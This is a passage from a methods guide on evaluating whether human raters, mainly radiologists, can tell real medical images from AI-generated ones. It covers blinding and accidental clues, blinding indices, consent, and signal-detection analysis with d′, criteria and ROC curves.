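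In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjustment for differences between people and between pictures. The link was about as strong for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones. The data can't show whether people like a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it.

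Asking about the source last, as recommended earlier for CEMIS, avoids planting a suspicion but does not stop raters from giving lower scores to images they believe are computer-generated. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people were randomly assigned to rate images either before or after sorting them into computer-generated and man-made. In both orders, the images they took for computer-generated scored lower.

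All of these experiments tested general participants, mostly on art, faces or online posts, so they don't show how much a label would sway a radiologist checking a pleural line. Prejudice probably affects a score for overall quality more than the answer to a concrete, checkable question, so blinding matters most when raters give broad impressions.

### Blind and open ratings in one stroke study

In *Using deep learning to shorten the acquisition time of brain MRI*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) hid the images' source from the raters in one experiment and revealed it in the next. Their software converts a blurry image, taken as part of a fast MRI scan for stroke patients, into a sharper T2-weighted image, which normally needs a separate scan.

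In the first experiment, two radiologists viewed 191 real and 191 synthetic images one at a time, labelled with random numbers, and judged whether each was real. One radiologist was right 69.9% of the time and the other 71.2%. Each mistook more than half of the synthetic images for real ones.

In the second experiment, the radiologists knew which images were real and rated the quality of the synthetic ones relative to them, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Overall quality averaged 3.43 for one radiologist and 3.51 for the other. These averages are hard to interpret because distrust of synthetic images may have made a radiologist score them too low, or being impressed by the technology may have made them score too high. The radiologists did not score the real images, so there is also no baseline.

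The differences between parts of the head are more trustworthy. Contrast in the middle ear scored 4.45 and 4.30, while sharpness in the sinuses scored only 2.05 and 1.63. The radiologists knew that all these regions were synthetic, so a prejudice about synthetic images in general can't easily explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the blurry input images are often distorted near the sinuses.

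Peng, Wu and colleagues could have kept the comparison with the real image and still hidden whether the image being rated was real or synthetic. For each patient, the radiologists would see the real image, labelled as the reference, beside an unlabelled image of the same slice. The unlabelled image would be either synthetic or a real image from a repeat scan, because an exact copy of the reference would be too easy to spot. If no repeat scan exists, the radiologists can rate real and synthetic images one at a time, without a reference.

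### Clues that researchers leave by accident

Leaving out the labels is not enough to blind raters, because researchers usually get real and synthetic images from different sources. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examines GenImage, a large collection for training software to detect AI-generated images. Its real photographs are stored as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to save space, while its synthetic images are uncompressed. Detectors trained on the collection partly learned to recognise JPEG compression. Compressing synthetic images made the detectors much more likely to accept them as real, and compressing previously uncompressed real photographs made the detectors better at recognising them as real.

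The same mismatch can distort conclusions about a detector. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the researchers compressed the images heavily. This was partly due to the file formats, since the real images were already compressed and initially lost less when compressed again. Correcting for the formats changed the trend.

People can't see a file format, but they can see what strong compression does, such as small square blocks and faint halos around sharp edges. Other differences are more obvious:

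| Clue | How it can reveal the source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File format and compression | Only the real images show blocks and halos | Use uncompressed originals, or compress the synthetic images to match |
| Resolution | A generator always produces the same size | Show every image at one size, large enough for the finding |
| Crop | Synthetic images are square and real ones are not | Crop all images to one shape without cutting off anything that matters |
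| Burned-in text | Real scans carry dates and initials, while synthetic ones have none or gibberish | Cover the same areas in every image |
| Metadata | The file names the scanner or the image model | Delete it from every file |
| File names | "gen_0412.png" | Use random numbers and keep the key separately |
| Grey levels | Real scans have more shades, or a blacker background | Convert all images to the same number of shades and the same brightness range |

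Saving a JPEG as a PNG, a format that keeps every pixel, does not undo the damage from compression. If the uncompressed originals are gone, the researchers should compress the synthetic images once at the same JPEG setting as the real ones and then save both sets as PNG.

Wang and colleagues exported their real X-rays as high-quality JPEGs and generated the synthetic ones as PNGs. The radiologists probably couldn't see a difference at that quality, but a viewer that displayed file names could have revealed which X-rays were real. The researchers did crop the real X-rays to squares to match the shape of the synthetic ones, though they acknowledge that this differs from how radiologists view X-rays at work.

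In *GenECG*, Bodagh, Tun and colleagues (2025) used 3D graphics software to turn recorded electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, into pictures that look like photographs of paper printouts. Real printouts often carry text, so they covered the places where text might appear. Health professionals then judged 30 real and 30 synthetic ECGs without knowing how many there were of each.

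Bodagh and colleagues ran three rounds and used participants' comments to improve the images between rounds. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 59.8% and then to 53.3%, close to guessing. Nobody could take part in more than one round. Otherwise, people from the first round would have used what they had learned about the fakes in the next one, much as Higaki's cardiologists did after a hint about blurred colours.

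The rule requires new participants each time, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from differences between the groups. Showing the previous round's images to a random part of each new group would separate this effect from that of the change in images. Bodagh and colleagues also showed everyone the images in the same order. Randomising the order for each person would have kept fatigue and practice from always affecting the same images.

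### When equalising hides real defects

Making images look alike can remove the faults that a study is supposed to find. According to the abstract of Tordjman's study, common signs of synthetic X-rays included uniform grain and overly smooth bone surfaces. Heavy compression or shrinking would smooth the real X-rays too. Radiologists might then fail to tell real X-rays from synthetic ones, and the researchers would think the generator was more realistic than it was because their own processing had hidden the differences.

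*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* reports, however, that heavy compression made images from one generator, BigGAN, easier for software to detect, even after the correction for file formats. One detector's AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. Researchers therefore can't assume that a processing step is harmless just because they apply it to every image.

A difference between sets of images should generally be left in if the people who use the images would see it too. If a generator makes bone too smooth, students who learn from its X-rays will see that smoothness, so raters should as well. If the researchers saved one set as low-quality JPEGs for convenience, the difference has nothing to do with the generator and should be removed.

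Whether to cover text in an image depends on what the raters are judging. Covering a garbled date makes sense if they are judging whether the anatomy looks real. But the labels in an exploded view of a pump are part of the drawing, and covering them would hide a misspelt part name or a line that ends at the wrong washer. If researchers are unsure how much the processing affects the ratings, they can have one group of raters judge a few dozen processed images and another group judge the originals, then compare the results.

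### Testing the files before the study

A simple classifier can find accidental clues to an image's source before any rater sees the images. The researchers record properties of each file, such as its width, height, size in bytes, number of grey levels, darkest and brightest values, and average brightness along its border. They then train a logistic regression or a small decision tree to predict the source from these properties, and measure its AUC on images it did not train on. Images from the same patient or prompt should all be in training or all in testing.

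An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no useful clue in these properties. With 50 real and 50 synthetic test images, chance can easily produce a value of 0.6. If the AUC is 0.95, the researchers should find out which property is responsible, correct it and run the test again.

Some clues that help a classifier won't help a person. For example, synthetic images with too little grain often produce smaller files, but raters won't know this unless the viewer shows the file size. The classifier should not receive the picture itself, because it might then detect faults that the raters are there to judge, such as smooth bone or a misplaced rib. A colleague who tries the study on the actual viewing software can catch clues that the classifier misses, such as synthetic images loading faster.

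### Asking raters what they guessed

Landsman, Fillery and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size calculations for blinding assessment*, say that researchers assess blinding to find out whether it failed and, if it did, whether this affected the results.

Researchers can check whether the blinding worked after the last rating. They should start with an open question, such as "What do you think this study was about?", and then ask whether anything seemed unusual. They should not reveal that some images were synthetic until raters have answered both questions. They should then show a sample of the images again and ask raters to guess the source of each, with "don't know" as an option.

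Bang's blinding index, which comes from clinical trials, summarises the guesses. Researchers calculate it separately for each source:

$$\mathrm{BI}=\frac{\text{right guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including “don't know”}}$$

The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose ten raters each guess the source of ten real and ten synthetic images, with these invented results:

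| Actual source | "Synthetic" | "Real" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 48 | 22 | 30 | (48 − 22)/100 = 0.26 |
| Real | 35 | 30 | 35 | (30 − 35)/100 = −0.05 |

The 95% confidence interval uses the shares of right guesses (*p*) and wrong guesses (*q*) among the *n* answers:

$$(p-q)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)+2pq}{n}}$$

This gives intervals of 0.10 to 0.42 for the synthetic images and −0.21 to 0.11 for the real ones. The first interval lies entirely above zero, but this could reflect a tendency to answer "synthetic" rather than recognition, since raters also called many real images synthetic. Raters who always answered "synthetic" would score 1 on synthetic images and −1 on real ones without recognising anything. Adding the two indices cancels out this tendency. The sum is 0.21, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.43, so the evidence that the blinding failed is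 weak.

These intervals are valid only if all 100 answers are independent, but each rater gave ten, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers should also report the index for each rater. Landsman and colleagues' worst-case formula gives a sample size of about 96 answers per source to estimate an index to within 0.2, and 384 to within 0.1. An image study will usually need more because each rater answers more than once.

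The R package described in *BI* (R Documentation) calculates Bang's index and the older James index from a table of guesses. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that both indices have considerable weaknesses and propose an alternative. Studies should report the full table of guesses beside any index, so that readers can see a leaning like the one above.

### When the blinding fails

In *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes*, Pula, Korbecki and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which blinding failed. They used brain CT scans from 50 patients with suspected stroke and produced two versions of each, one using AI to reduce noise and the other using a conventional method. Four readers rated all 100 images without being told which method had been used.

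The readers recognised 77% of the AI versions and 67% of the conventional ones. With only two possible answers, Bang's index is twice the share of correct guesses, minus 1, so it was 0.54 for the AI versions and 0.34 for the conventional ones. The sum of 0.88 is far too large to be explained by readers favouring one answer. Individual readers were right between 57% and 81% of the time.

The readers gave the AI versions clearly better scores for image quality, with odds ratios of about 3 to 4. Pula and colleagues accept that recognising the method may have influenced these scores. The readers' guesses can't prove that it did, because if the AI versions really looked cleaner, readers could have guessed the method from the better quality. Chen and colleagues' result has the same problem, since a link between scores and guesses doesn't show which influenced the other.

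Such beliefs less easily distort judgements on a task with a right answer. The readers also judged whether each scan showed a stroke, and were right for 80% of the AI versions and 76% of the conventional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI versions looked better to these readers, but gives little evidence that they improved diagnosis.

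Researchers can't repair a failed blind afterwards. Dropping the raters who were good at guessing which images were AI-generated would remove the most observant people, and dropping the images they recognised would remove the least convincing fakes. It is better to keep all the ratings, show the results separately for raters who guessed well and badly, and put more weight on questions with a checkable answer.

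### Consent and debriefing

The raters are taking part in research, so they need to consent to it. Wang and colleagues' ethics board waived patient consent for their study of existing X-rays, but such a waiver does not cover the radiologists who judge the images.

Hiding the purpose means that raters agree without knowing everything. An ethics committee should approve this in advance, and the consent form should be honest about the gap. It might say:

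> You will rate the quality of about 150 X-rays and give a diagnosis for each. This takes around three hours. We cannot explain the full purpose beforehand because that could affect your answers. We will explain it at the end, and you can then withdraw your data.

Withholding a fact is easier to justify than stating a false one. This form does not claim that all the X-rays are real. *Where does the bias begin?* describes an experiment in which 65 people saw pairs of paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-generated, although AI had made them all. False labels were the only way to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the painting. Most studies of image quality don't need false labels and can leave labels out.

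Researchers should debrief each rater as soon as the rater has finished and answered the questions about suspicion. They explain what they hid and why, show which images were synthetic and repeat the offer to withdraw. They should also ask raters not to share this with colleagues who have yet to take part, because one conversation between radiologists in the same department could reveal the study's purpose to the rest of the panel.

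Professionals may be embarrassed to learn that they diagnosed a fracture in a synthetic image. Researchers can reassure them by explaining that many colleagues did the same and promising that nobody will pass individual scores to their employer. The synthetic images should also stay out of the hospital's clinical archive, where someone could later mistake them for a real patient's scans.

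## Analysing real-or-synthetic judgements

The percentage of correct answers, the obvious summary of a real-or-synthetic test, depends on how well the raters can tell the images apart, but also on the mix of real and synthetic images and on how readily the raters say "synthetic".

The four radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues gave 6,400 answers. They called synthetic X-rays synthetic in 2,306 of 5,120 answers, a sensitivity of 45.0%, and real X-rays real in 1,183 of 1,280, a specificity of 92.4%. Overall, 54.5% of their answers were correct, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but this figure depends on the share of synthetic images. Because that share was 80%, calling every X-ray synthetic would have scored 80%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the radiologists would have scored 68.7% on an even mix and 91.9% if only 1% of the images had been synthetic.

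A fair summary has to use both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of AI-generated portraits, but it also called 68.2% of real photographs AI-generated.

### How d′ and the criterion work

Signal detection theory separates raters' ability to spot synthetic images from their readiness to answer "synthetic". It assumes that each image gives a rater an impression of how synthetic it looks. Synthetic images look more synthetic on average, but some real images look odd and some synthetic ones look perfect. The rater says "synthetic" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more synthetic images but also causes more false alarms.

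If *H* is the share of synthetic images that a rater calls synthetic, and *F* is the share of real images that the rater calls synthetic, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, `NORMSINV` does the conversion.

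The first measure, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of synthetic and real images, in standard deviations. At 0, the rater can't tell them apart. When half the images are synthetic, a rater who favours neither answer gets 69% right with a d′ of 1 and 84% with a d′ of 2. The criterion *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive *c* means the rater leans towards "real", and a negative *c* towards "synthetic". In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for *c*, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

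For Wang and colleagues' radiologists, *H* is 0.450 and *F* is 0.076, so the *z* values are −0.12 and −1.43. That gives a d′ of 1.31 and a *c* of 0.78. The radiologists could partly tell real from synthetic X-rays, but leaned strongly towards answering "real". With the same d′ and the best cut-off for this mix of images (a *c* of about −1.1), they would have been right 83% of the time. They had no reason to choose that cut-off, because nobody had told them that most of the images were synthetic.

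A rater's criterion, *c*, can change from one study to the next. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, in which examiners classified tumours as benign or malignant, therefore treats *c* as a description of how each examiner answered in that study, not as a personal trait. Instructions can also change the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-ray differently, and that different criteria were part of the reason.

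The two measures can also show whether training has made raters better at distinguishing real from synthetic images or only more likely to answer "AI-generated". In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised the analysts' d′ by 0.36, while their criterion moved towards "AI-generated" by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

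### Two studies with similar scores and different conclusions

In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN to convert standard MRI scans of pituitary tumours into diffusion-weighted images and related maps. These images and maps help surgeons predict whether a tumour is soft or fibrous, but normally need an extra scan. Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of experience, judged 25 real and 25 synthetic images of each of three types.

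The first neuroradiologist recognised 17.3% of the synthetic images and 80.0% of the real ones, so *H* is 0.173 and *F* is 0.200. The *z* values are −0.94 and −0.84, which gives a d′ of −0.10 and a *c* of 0.89. The same calculation for the other results described so far gives:

| Raters and images | *H* | *F* | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists, chest X-rays | 0.450 | 0.076 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
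| First neuroradiologist, pituitary MRI | 0.173 | 0.200 | −0.10 | 0.89 |
| Second neuroradiologist, pituitary MRI | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, portraits | 0.962 | 0.682 | 1.30 | −1.12 |
| People, the same portraits | 0.847 | 0.143 | 2.09 | 0.02 |

The second neuroradiologist was right 52.0% of the time, close to the 54.5% in the X-ray study. Yet the radiologists could clearly tell the images apart, while the neuroradiologists hardly could, if at all. Both groups leaned towards "real" to a similar degree. Claude Opus 4.8 had about the same d′ as the radiologists but leaned towards "synthetic", although equal d′ values don't imply equal skill when the images differ.

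Calculating d′ can also show that raters who seem to be guessing have some ability to tell real images from synthetic ones. The radiologists tested by Myong and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.9, although their sensitivity was not significantly better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues' sample was too small to show that the neuroradiologists had no ability to tell the images apart. If the first neuroradiologist's 150 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ is about −0.6 to 0.4. (The paper's table of answers differs from its text by one image for each reader, which would change the two d′ values to −0.05 and 0.21.) To claim that raters can't tell the images apart, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

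The two neuroradiologists largely agreed on which images looked synthetic (ICC 0.85). They were probably reacting to the same features, but those features were about as common in real images as in synthetic ones.

A d′ slightly below zero is usually due to chance. A clearly negative one means raters see a difference but interpret it the wrong way round, or they mixed up the response buttons. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, untrained people with ordinary face recognition skills scored below chance. People often find faces from GANs more realistic than real ones. Raters who score clearly below chance would do well if they learned to reverse their answers, so their scores don't mean that the synthetic images match the real ones.

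The formula fails if a rater never calls a real image synthetic, or identifies every synthetic one, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one solution, which is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of images of each kind. With no false alarms on 25 real images, *F* becomes 0.5/26, or 0.019. Proponents of this correction apply it to every rater, not just those with extreme results.

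### Which X-rays the radiologists recognised

Wang and colleagues used two models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to make their 1,280 synthetic X-rays in two ways. In text-only generation, the model received the patient's age and sex and the findings from a real radiology report. In image-conditioned generation, it also received a healthy X-ray from someone of the same sex and a similar age, and had to add the disease. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only images and 34.0% of the image-conditioned ones as synthetic.

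| Model and method | Recognised as synthetic | Pneumothorax only | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, text only | 48.7% | 64.1% | 1.40 |
| gpt-image-2, image-conditioned | 30.2% | 40.3% | 0.91 |
| Gemini, text only | 63.5% | 73.4% | 1.78 |
| Gemini, image-conditioned | 37.8% | 43.1% | 1.12 |

The d′ values cover all four diseases and use the same *F* of 0.076, since there was only one set of real X-rays. Wang and colleagues think the healthy X-ray helps because the model can keep its anatomy, grey levels and noise. In text-only generation, the model has to create all of these.

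They analysed the answers with a mixed logistic regression, the two-category form of the ordinal model described earlier, with effects for the radiologists and for the cases the images were based on. The odds of recognising an image were about a quarter as high with image conditioning as without (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.40, probably mostly because pooling radiologists and cases that differ a lot tends to move an odds ratio towards 1.

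The odds that the radiologists recognised an image as synthetic were 2.26 times as high for Gemini's images as for gpt-image-2's (1.59 to 3.20), and 3.25 times as high for pneumothorax as for enlarged hearts (2.13 to 4.95). The odds for the other two diseases did not differ significantly from those for enlarged hearts. The radiologists were less likely to recognise images of men than of women (odds ratio 0.75), and the patient's age made no significant difference.

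This regression includes only the synthetic images, so it can't distinguish better recognition of synthetic images from a greater tendency to call any image synthetic. Comparisons between the models or the two methods don't have this problem, because the radiologists didn't know which had produced an image and couldn't adjust their criterion to it. But they did see the disease and the patient's sex beside every image. If they distrusted pneumothorax X-rays in general, they would have called more of the synthetic ones synthetic without being any better at recognising them. To check for this, one could include the real X-rays in the regression and test whether the difference in judgements between real and synthetic images varies with the disease.

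### The paired stage

Each radiologist then saw the image-conditioned X-rays they had mistaken for real, each beside the real X-ray from the same case, and had to pick the synthetic one. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1% of pairs with gpt-image-2 images (707 of 894) and 84.4% of pairs with Gemini images (672 of 796).

The detection rates of 79.1% and 84.4% should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference is large. Comparing them with the first-stage rates of 30.2% and 37.8% does not show that seeing the images side by side more than doubled detection, because the paired stage left out every image that the radiologist had already recognised. The first-stage detection rate on the remaining images was zero by definition, and guessing alone would have raised it to 50%.

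The number of pairs also reveals how many images each radiologist had recognised in the first stage, out of 320 from each model:

| Radiologist | gpt-image-2, recognised alone | gpt-image-2, correct in pairs | Gemini, recognised alone | Gemini, correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 98% | 46% | 97% |
| 2 | 30% | 92% | 31% | 91% |
| 3 | 46% | 72% | 56% | 69% |
| 4 | 5% | 61% | 19% | 78% |

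Radiologist 2 recognised fewer synthetic images than radiologist 3 when they were shown singly, but did much better when they were shown in pairs. The most likely explanation is that radiologist 2 could tell real from synthetic at least as well but was more reluctant to say "synthetic". Radiologist 4 recognised only 15 of the 320 gpt-image-2 images shown singly and had trouble with them in pairs too, so caution can't fully explain that low score.

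The difference between the two models in the paired stage was statistically significant overall, but individually only for radiologist 4. Each radiologist also saw a different set of leftover images for each model, so the paired stage is a weaker basis for comparing the models than the first stage.

### Why pooling raters distorts d′

The d′ of 1.31 comes from pooling the answers of four people who clearly had different criteria, which usually makes d′ too low. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2. One is cautious, with an *H* of 50% and an *F* of 2.3%. The other is suspicious, with an *H* of 97.7% and an *F* of 50%. Their average rates are 73.9% and 26.1%, which give a d′ of only 1.28.

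Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008) describe the same problem in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*. When they average over items that prompt different criteria, a true d′ of 2 is estimated as 1.43. They stress that collecting more data doesn't help, because the error comes from the averaging. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar criteria and sensitivity.

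The simplest remedy is to calculate d′ and *c* for each rater and report them all, with the mean. If the raters saw few images, a mixed model is better:

$$P(\text{“synthetic”})=\Phi\left(d'_r\,x_i-c_r+u_i\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of *z*, and *x* is ½ for a synthetic image and −½ for a real one. Each rater *r* has a separate d′ and *c*, and *u* is how synthetic image *i* looks compared with others from the same source. The function `glmer` in the R package `lme4`, which Wang and colleagues used for their regression, can fit this model with a probit link. Its d′ will usually be somewhat larger than a d′ calculated from raw rates, because the model separates differences between images from noise, so the two are not directly comparable.

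### When synthetic images are rare

Someone who finds a suspicious X-ray in a hospital archive wants to know how likely it is to be synthetic. That depends on *H* and *F*, and also on the share *p* of images that are synthetic:

$$P(\text{synthetic, given a “synthetic” answer})=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

With Wang and colleagues' rates, the results are:

| Share of synthetic images | "Synthetic" answers that are right | "Real" answers that are right |
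|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in the study) | 96% | 30% |
| 50% | 86% | 63% |
| 10% | 40% | 94% |
| 1% | 6% | 99% |

The second column falls so far because, when synthetic images are rare, most of the images that raters call synthetic are real. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays were synthetic, the radiologists would catch 45 of them but would also call about 750 of the 9,900 real X-rays synthetic. Only 45 of their roughly 795 "synthetic" judgements would be right. The same would happen to a publisher who screened thousands of illustrations for a few AI-generated ones.

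These figures assume that radiologists would answer the same way whatever the share of synthetic X-rays. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high share in their study may have affected the radiologists' vigilance and criterion. With a d′ of 1.31, hospital radiologists who became cautious enough to call only 1% of real X-rays synthetic would catch about 15% of the synthetic ones. If one X-ray in a hundred were synthetic, only about 14% of those they called synthetic would actually be synthetic.

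People may also be more inclined to judge something "real" in everyday life than in a study. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* makes this point about its own participants, who knew that some of the faces and voices were synthetic.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes-or-no answer reveals what a rater does at one cut-off. A confidence rating reveals several at once. Suppose a rater judges 100 synthetic and 100 real images on a six-step scale, with these invented results:

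| Answer | Synthetic images | Real images | *H* if this answer and those above count as "synthetic" | *F* | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely synthetic | 30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| Probably synthetic | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| Perhaps synthetic | 15 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Perhaps real | 15 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Probably real | 12 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Definitely real | 8 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

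The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *H* against *F* for each row, with straight lines joining the points from the bottom left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.73 here, and perfect separation would give 1.

In the last column, d′ should be the same in every row, but it falls from 1.12 to 0.73 as the cut-off becomes more lenient. This happens when impressions of synthetic images vary more than impressions of real ones, for example because some fakes are obvious and others are flawless. The formula for d′ assumes equal variation, and you can't check this assumption from yes-or-no answers.

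In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) show that the problem can reverse a ranking. In their example, two invented people, Tim and John, try to tell objects they have seen before from new ones. Tim has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and John has 80% and 15%. John's d′ is higher (1.9 against 1.3), but the full range of memory strengths behind their answers shows that Tim would get more hits than John at any false-alarm rate, so Tim has the better memory. Brady and colleagues recommend paired choice where possible, and an ROC curve otherwise.

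Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) used confidence ratings in *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*. They trained GANs on three collections of mammograms to make fatty breasts look dense, since tumours are harder to find in dense tissue. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated 90 real and 90 synthetic mammograms on a six-step scale from real to fake. The researchers converted the steps into probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, though any numbers in the same order would have given the same points on the curve. The average AUC of the three readers depended on the training collection and on the view:

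| Training collection | View from above | Angled side view |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM | 0.615 | 0.743 |
| CSAW | 0.675 | 0.704 |
| BCDR | 0.824 | 0.954 |

The BCDR images were easy to recognise, probably because that collection contains old digitised films, while the mammograms being converted came from a modern digital scanner. Individual readers' AUCs ranged from 0.489 to 0.962. For the CSAW images from above, one reader scored 0.887 and another 0.489. The balanced design implies that each of these values was based on about 15 synthetic and 15 real images. With so few images, an AUC of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

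Garrucho and colleagues shrank all the mammograms to at most 532 pixels high to hide the blur and checkerboard patterns that their GANs produce, so that the readers would judge the anatomy. The AUCs are therefore weak evidence of whether a radiologist would recognise the synthetic images at full size.

### Why paired choice measures the same thing

In a paired forced choice, the rater sees a real and a synthetic image and picks the one that looks more synthetic. The AUC is the probability that the synthetic image in a randomly chosen pair looks more synthetic than the real one, so in theory it equals the proportion of correct answers.

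In the invented ratings above, the 100 synthetic and 100 real images form 10,000 pairs of one synthetic and one real image. The synthetic image has the more suspicious rating in 6,650 pairs, and the two ratings are tied in 1,375. Counting half of the ties as correct gives 7,337.5 out of 10,000, or 0.73, the same as the area under the curve.

If the assumptions behind d′ hold, it also converts directly into paired-choice accuracy:

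$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A d′ of 1.31 corresponds to 82%. Some papers instead calculate an AUC from yes-or-no answers by averaging sensitivity and specificity, as Xu and colleagues did for breast ultrasound. This method gives 0.69 for the chest X-rays. It usually underestimates the area because it joins a single point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines, so AUCs from different papers are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

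The conversion predicts that Wang and colleagues' radiologists would be right for 74% of all pairs with image-conditioned gpt-image-2 images and 79% of those with Gemini images. They scored 79.1% and 84.4%, even though the pairs included only images they had missed, which should have been harder than average. Pooling probably made the predictions too low. The real X-ray in each pair came from the same case as the synthetic one, which may have made differences easier to see. If a radiologist had missed both models' versions of a case, the same real X-ray appeared in two pairs, so anyone who remembered it could work out which image was real.

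Paired choice removes bias towards answering "real" or "synthetic", but raters can still favour one position, such as the left. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which analyses a Turing test with written answers, measures this position bias with *c*. When the judges were language models, GPT-4 showed a noticeable bias and GPT-5 a much smaller one. Researchers should put the synthetic image on each side equally often and report accuracy for each side.

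### What 50% accuracy leaves open

Liu and colleagues tested software that simulates PET scans of lung cancer. These scans show how much sugar tissue absorbs. Five physicians and a physicist, with 7 to 40 years of experience, each saw 50 pairs of scans, one real and one synthetic, and tried to pick the real one. Their scores ranged from 44% to 58% and averaged 52%, although the text of the paper gives 164 correct answers out of 300, or 55%.

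The experts also rated their confidence. They were highly confident in 71 of the 164 correct answers and 34 of the 136 wrong ones. They were right 68% of the time when highly confident and 48% of the time otherwise. This suggests that a minority of the synthetic scans had recognisable faults, which was not apparent from the overall score. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same six people gave all the answers.

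Even a score of exactly 50% would not prove that the synthetic and real images have the same distribution, with every kind of image equally common in both sets. To explain why, Liu and colleagues imagine an observer that calculates one number from each image and picks the image with the higher number as real. If it is right half the time, the numbers may have the same distribution in both sets, but the images can still differ in ways the number doesn't capture. For example, an expert who judges X-rays only by the texture of the lungs will score 50% against a generator that gets the texture right but always leaves out a rib.

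The numbers can also differ. Suppose half the synthetic scans are too bright and half are too dark. An observer that always picks the brighter scan will be right half the time, while one that picks the scan with more normal brightness will do much better.

To detect every possible difference, Liu and colleagues turn to the ideal observer, a mathematical rule that uses all the information in an image. It calculates how probable the image is among real images, divides that by how probable it is among synthetic ones, and picks the image with the higher ratio. No other observer can do better. They show that its AUC is approximately

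$$\mathrm{AUC}\approx\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\sqrt{2D_B}\right),\qquad D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{q_r(f)\,q_s(f)}\,df$$

where *q*ᵣ and *q*ₛ are the probability distributions of real and synthetic images *f*, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. If they are identical, it equals 1, the Bhattacharyya distance *D*_B is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. If the integral is 0.9, the AUC is already about 0.74. For two normal curves of equal width, *D*_B is d′²/8, and the formula turns into the conversion from d′ given above.

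For the ideal observer, then, 50% does mean that the distributions match. Nobody can run this test exactly, because it requires the probability of every possible image. Liu and colleagues also warn against using the formula to interpret human experts' scores. But the ideal observer is at least as good as any other, so any other observer's AUC is a lower limit on the ideal observer's. If experts score 50% and a neural network scores 90% on images it did not train on, the two sets differ in some way that the experts missed or could not see. The researchers then have to find out whether the network is using anatomy, noise or a leftover clue such as file compression.

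## Measuring agreement and controlling rater bias

Three problems with raters' judgements can make a mean score or a d′ misleading. Raters can disagree with each other, as when one radiologist sees a pleural line and another doesn't. A rater can be inconsistent and give the same X-ray a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Thursday. All the raters can also share a bias. If three engineers learned to service a pump from the same outdated manual, they may all mark a correctly drawn seal as backwards.

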